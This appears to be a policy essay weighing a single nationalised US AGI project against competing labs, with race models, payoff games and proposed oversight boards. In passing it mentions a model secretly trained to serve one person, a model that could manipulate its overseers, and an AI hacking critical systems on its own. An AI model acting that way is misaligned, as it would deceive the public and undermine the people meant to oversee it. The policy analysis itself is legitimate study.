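Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some form of project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. He thought the state would not have to own the labs, and that their relationship with the Defense Department might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

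He offered this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued for it. He doubted that any private company could keep its weights from Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies' help, and he did not want a chief executive to command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also expected a period of very rapid progress that would require life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence, and he thought regulators would be too slow to handle it. He therefore considered plans to license frontier AI a "category error".

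Part of his forecast can already be checked, although its date has not arrived. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push the US government into taking charge. Mythos Preview and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came fairly close to this. The government responded with 18 days of export controls, a voluntary testing framework and a non-binding accord. Officials became much more involved, as he had predicted, but left development to competing firms.

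The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, began the recommendations in its *2024 Executive Summary* by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The details, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, were more modest. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX Rating", the military's highest priority for orders, for items the AI industry needs. It considered the United States and China "neck and neck" in critical technologies overall, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

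The Commission's programme could leave competition intact, because contracts with several companies would speed up the industry without merging it. A bill in Congress, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill (S. 2938), would go further by having the Energy Department include "potential nationalization" among its options for managing superintelligence. The Cairo Review found similar wording in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and took it as an early sign of contingency planning.

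### What could lead a government to take over

The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten control in stages. Officials would first demand information about models and computing clusters, then require government approval for some training runs and releases. Next, they would bring the labs into classified work and direct part of their capacity. Outright nationalisation would become a serious option only if those measures failed or there were a crisis.

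Four developments could push the United States towards the later stages. A model could cross a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology or autonomous research. Officials could learn of a major training run too late, or be unable to evaluate it. The armed forces could come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access. Or China could make a breakthrough that seemed to threaten the American lead. Training approval would make the second much less likely, because officials would know about every large declared run before it began. Approval could therefore reduce the pressure for a takeover, even though it is also a step towards one.

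Beijing might intervene if an indispensable lab resisted state guidance, or if a model caused a major safety or political incident. It might also do so during a war or an acute crisis over Taiwan, or if Chinese labs moved their computing abroad, beyond the state's reach. According to the Cairo Review, the most important condition may be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private firms with other priorities. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences, party oversight and control over chips.

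Each government could therefore react to the other's progress by taking over its own labs. The Cairo Review warns that each already tends to mistake the other's partial controls for full militarisation. An American project named after the Manhattan Project would make that mistake more likely.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

The Manhattan Project had no existing industry to absorb, and the government was the only possible customer for atomic bombs. The project spent about $2 billion over several years, very roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 alone. A centralised AI project would have to absorb companies with private shareholders, foreign staff and paying customers all over the world.

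The wartime project was also slower and less secure than its reputation suggests. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and that the full-scale effort began more than two years after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. Despite heavy secrecy, spies passed key information to the Soviet Union.

A secret project makes sense if the government can keep a rival from repeating some hard step. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks is such a step, because a few engineers at the author's company built an effective version in a few months. Advanced chips are a better candidate, but the United States can restrict their export without merging its labs.

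Aschenbrenner also mentions the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing developed it with the military and later used what it learned from its bombers to build airliners. The B-29 is a closer parallel to today's labs, which already have commercial products, but it supports the case for contracts with private firms at least as well as the case for a single project.

### What one project would change

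The most systematic comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. It compares one project with several on domestic racing, racing with China, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

Merging the labs would leave no domestic competitor to race against, but Forethought expects this to help less than it first seems, because teams within one project can still compete and regulation could slow a race between separate firms. Competition also benefits safety because firms look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

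The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merger would pool the labs' chips, which should lengthen the American lead and let the project slow down later, when caution mattered most. According to the late-2025 figures, the five frontier developers together had between 4.1 and 7.4 million chips, or 2.4 to 4.4 times as many as the largest developer alone. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, pooling the chips would be equivalent to about five to eight months of progress. The project would get this gain only once, and only if it stopped using the chips to serve customers.

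China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more quickly. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The American project could lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas than competing firms would. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

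A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract more determined attacks, and sooner. Some weaknesses depend on the number of employees and buildings, which a merger does not necessarily reduce. Forethought therefore thinks that merging would protect model weights more against less capable thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

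Forethought worries most about concentration of power. With several labs, outsiders with the right expertise can notice and expose wrongdoing, and each lab has to sell good models to keep up with the others. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also have closer ties to the president, and its staff could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone.

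Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because of this last risk, but it considers the question very unclear. It thinks that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than which one is chosen. One of its suggestions for keeping several projects safe is a central body whose approval would be required to train significantly more capable models.

### The steps that carry most weight

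Forethought assumes that regulation can restrain a domestic race. The American record so far only weakly supports this assumption, because the companies' recent commitments are voluntary. But a government that cannot pass or enforce good rules for five firms might also manage one project badly, and Forethought acknowledges that both arrangements need a competent government to work well.

It also assumes that China would speed up in response. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no clear public sign that China is now trying to reach superintelligence first. That makes the worry more serious, because an American project could start a race that has not yet begun. But China might lack the chips to keep up, and Forethought accepts that a merger could then lengthen the American lead and reduce racing.

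The conclusion depends most of all on how one weighs the risk that people lose control of AI against the risk of dictatorship. Forethought puts the risk from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a merger removed a quarter of the risk of losing control but added 3 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control were 8 per cent, the merger would reduce it by only 2 points, but if it were 40 per cent, the merger would reduce it by 10. Two people who agreed about a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to have one, because they started with different estimates of that risk.

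Some supporters avoid this comparison by arguing that centralisation will happen anyway. One reason they give is that frontier training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that if revenues are more than twice the cost of training, two projects can split the market and both make money. Another reason is that the first lab to automate its research might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A government could prevent this by making the leader sell access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best.

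### A model of the race

The racing model from the previous section can also describe a merger of the labs. In the 2013 version of *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each of n teams a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

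A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. Here e is the level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters less when µ is small, because a team can then overtake a more capable rival by taking fewer safety precautions.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader works at safety s, the second team has to go down to s − Δ to catch up. Its payoff from winning would then be s − Δ, while its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as

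s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. A close race is a dangerous one. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the overall risk of disaster. The formulas for two or more teams are:

- if no team knows any capability, even its own: 1 − µ/(en), for µ ≤ en
- if each team knows only its own: 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for µ ≤ en − e + 1
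- if every team knows all of them: 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ], for µ ≥ e

Take five American labs and one Chinese lab, with µ = 1, e = 0.5 and full information. The risk is

1 − 1/(0.5 × 7) + 0.5⁷/(0.5 × 7) ≈ 0.72

If the American labs merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to

1 − 1/(0.5 × 3) + 0.5³/(0.5 × 3) ≈ 0.42

But if the merger alarms China and doubles the enmity to 1, the risk is 0.67, and most of the benefit disappears.

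| Teams and enmity (µ = 1) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six teams, e = 0.5 | 67% | 76% | 72% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages show that a merger's value depends heavily on how the remaining rival reacts, which is also one of the main uncertainties in Forethought's comparison. They are not estimates of the real danger, because these inputs are invented.

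Risk in the model is lowest when teams do not know their own or their rivals' capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them win. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

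If racing were the only reason anyone skimped on safety, a team with no rival would choose complete safety, since it would gain nothing by hurrying. But a real state project could still cause a disaster because its engineers misunderstood the model or the president wanted a result before an election.

The central assumption is that teams may choose any level of safety, which would no longer hold if a regulator enforced a minimum. If all six teams had to work at 0.9 or above, the risk could not exceed 10 per cent. That limit would apply to any number of teams, however much they disliked one another. Merging the American labs could then reduce the risk by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 30 without regulation.

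This supports supervised competition only if the regulator can measure safety and enforce its rule on every team. Before training, a regulator can measure safety only roughly, and an American regulator cannot enforce the rule in China. In the model, if American teams must work at a safety level of 0.9, a foreign team working at 0.5 makes up for a capability gap of 0.4. That gap is 40 per cent of the whole capability range when µ = 1, but 4 per cent when µ = 10. A safety floor therefore reduces the American lead only slightly if skill and chips matter much more than corner-cutting.

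### Who would control the project?

Supporters and critics of a centralised project both fear that someone could use AI to seize power, but they worry about different people. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have long kept the American armed forces under control.

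Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the people who control it the same advantage over the rest of their own country. A coup normally needs many soldiers, some of whom may refuse, but AI agents would refuse only if someone had trained them to. They conclude that such a system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and they doubt that a hurried, secret project would leave time to work out how.

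Competition between private firms can preserve a company's ability to refuse the government. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. In a state project, employees could object or resign, but no outside company could refuse, and the government would keep the weights.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes the fullest set of safeguards, but takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Under its plan, even a state project would need approval to train models. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with a legal veto over training runs at each new scale of computation, and over the internal use of finished models. The project's engineers would have to present evidence of safety before and after pretraining, before internal use, and before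 giving a model wider access. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Any technical employee could stop a run immediately. Keeping it stopped would require the agreement of increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. One designated person would carry out the order and avoid all contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Employees could also challenge a safety decision before an independent panel, using a representative to stay anonymous. A special inspector general could audit the project, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

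Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project, unlike several regulated firms, could keep to its own stopping rules without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. Competition from China would remain, and her plan includes a division to follow foreign progress and prepare for diplomatic crises.

Her safeguards would protect much better against accidents than against abuse. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave its strategic use to others. It could block a run that seemed likely to produce an uncontrollable model, but not an order to use an obedient one against the president's opponents. She leaves concentration of power outside her paper's scope.

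To address that problem, Forethought suggests that Congress could limit the project to pretraining and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Congress could also forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Such rules would be easier to abandon than real competition, though. A state monopoly could hoard its best model without losing customers to rivals, as a private lab would. Forethought has not seen a convincing way to make a project obey its limits once it has become very powerful.

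### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Opponents of training approval often argue that any American delay helps China. In September 2026, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The argument's strength depends on the kind of restraint. A short review of each run should reduce the American lead only slightly, because research continues while one run waits, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's postponement suggests. Repeated refusals, or a pause with no end date, could reduce it much more.

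Some restraint would protect America's lead over China. If China can steal American models' weights, it can catch up at almost no cost, however fast American labs train. A licence that required good security might slow a lab by a few weeks but keep it from losing a lead of many months.

Aschenbrenner's more sophisticated argument for racing is that the United States should build a long lead and use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires a government willing to give up some of its lead, and they see little concern in the Trump administration about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The plan also requires China to accept American supremacy without a fight. Even if the plan worked, the winner's leaders might use the technology to stay in power.

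They also question whether there is a race to superintelligence at all, since secrecy and technology controls are not comparable to those of the nuclear arms race. The US government has repeatedly loosened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a race for survival. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government could keep its real aims secret. But that possibility is a poor reason to assume there is a race, particularly if acting on the assumption would start one.

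Katzke and Futerman accept the usual premises of the race for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this. They conclude that a state race would then defeat its own purpose. China could keep pace if it can spy on the American project, and would have reason to attack the project before it succeeds if it can't. Moving fast enough to gain a decisive advantage would also make the system harder to control. Even a government that overcame both dangers might destroy the democracy it had meant to protect.

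They illustrate the choice with a simple game. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p does better by holding back too if

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9

With these payoffs, an 11 per cent chance that the other side will show restraint is enough to make restraint the better choice, so inspections would not have to be perfect. This differs from the race between labs in the previous section, where each lab did better by rushing regardless of what the other did.

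The result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If American leaders valued sole possession of superintelligence at 12, they would race even if they were certain that China would not. Katzke and Futerman give their own example in which racing is rational. American leaders think their project has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, but that if they stop, there is a 20 per cent chance China will build superintelligence. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it themselves. An agreement with inspections would change their decision if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

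Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use their own mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

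All of this applies most clearly to a race for a sudden, decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman note that other countries can keep up if military benefits arrive gradually. Neither a desperate race nor an attack would then make much sense. Training approval would be useful in either case, because a government that already approves its own large runs could refuse them if it signed an agreement to stop. Such an agreement would become harder to enforce as dangerous training came to need less computing power.

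A joint international project would try to end the race altogether. Rendall and colleagues compare such proposals with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The leader in AI would face a similar demand to share its advantage before it trusted the others. The project would also concentrate power even further unless several governments could each veto its decisions. Aschenbrenner prefers an alliance of democracies, modelled on the wartime agreement between Britain and the United States to pool their nuclear work. The alliance would offer other countries the civilian benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Allies could restrain Washington to some extent, but China would have to accept permanent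 second place or keep racing. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if larger schemes fail, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI.
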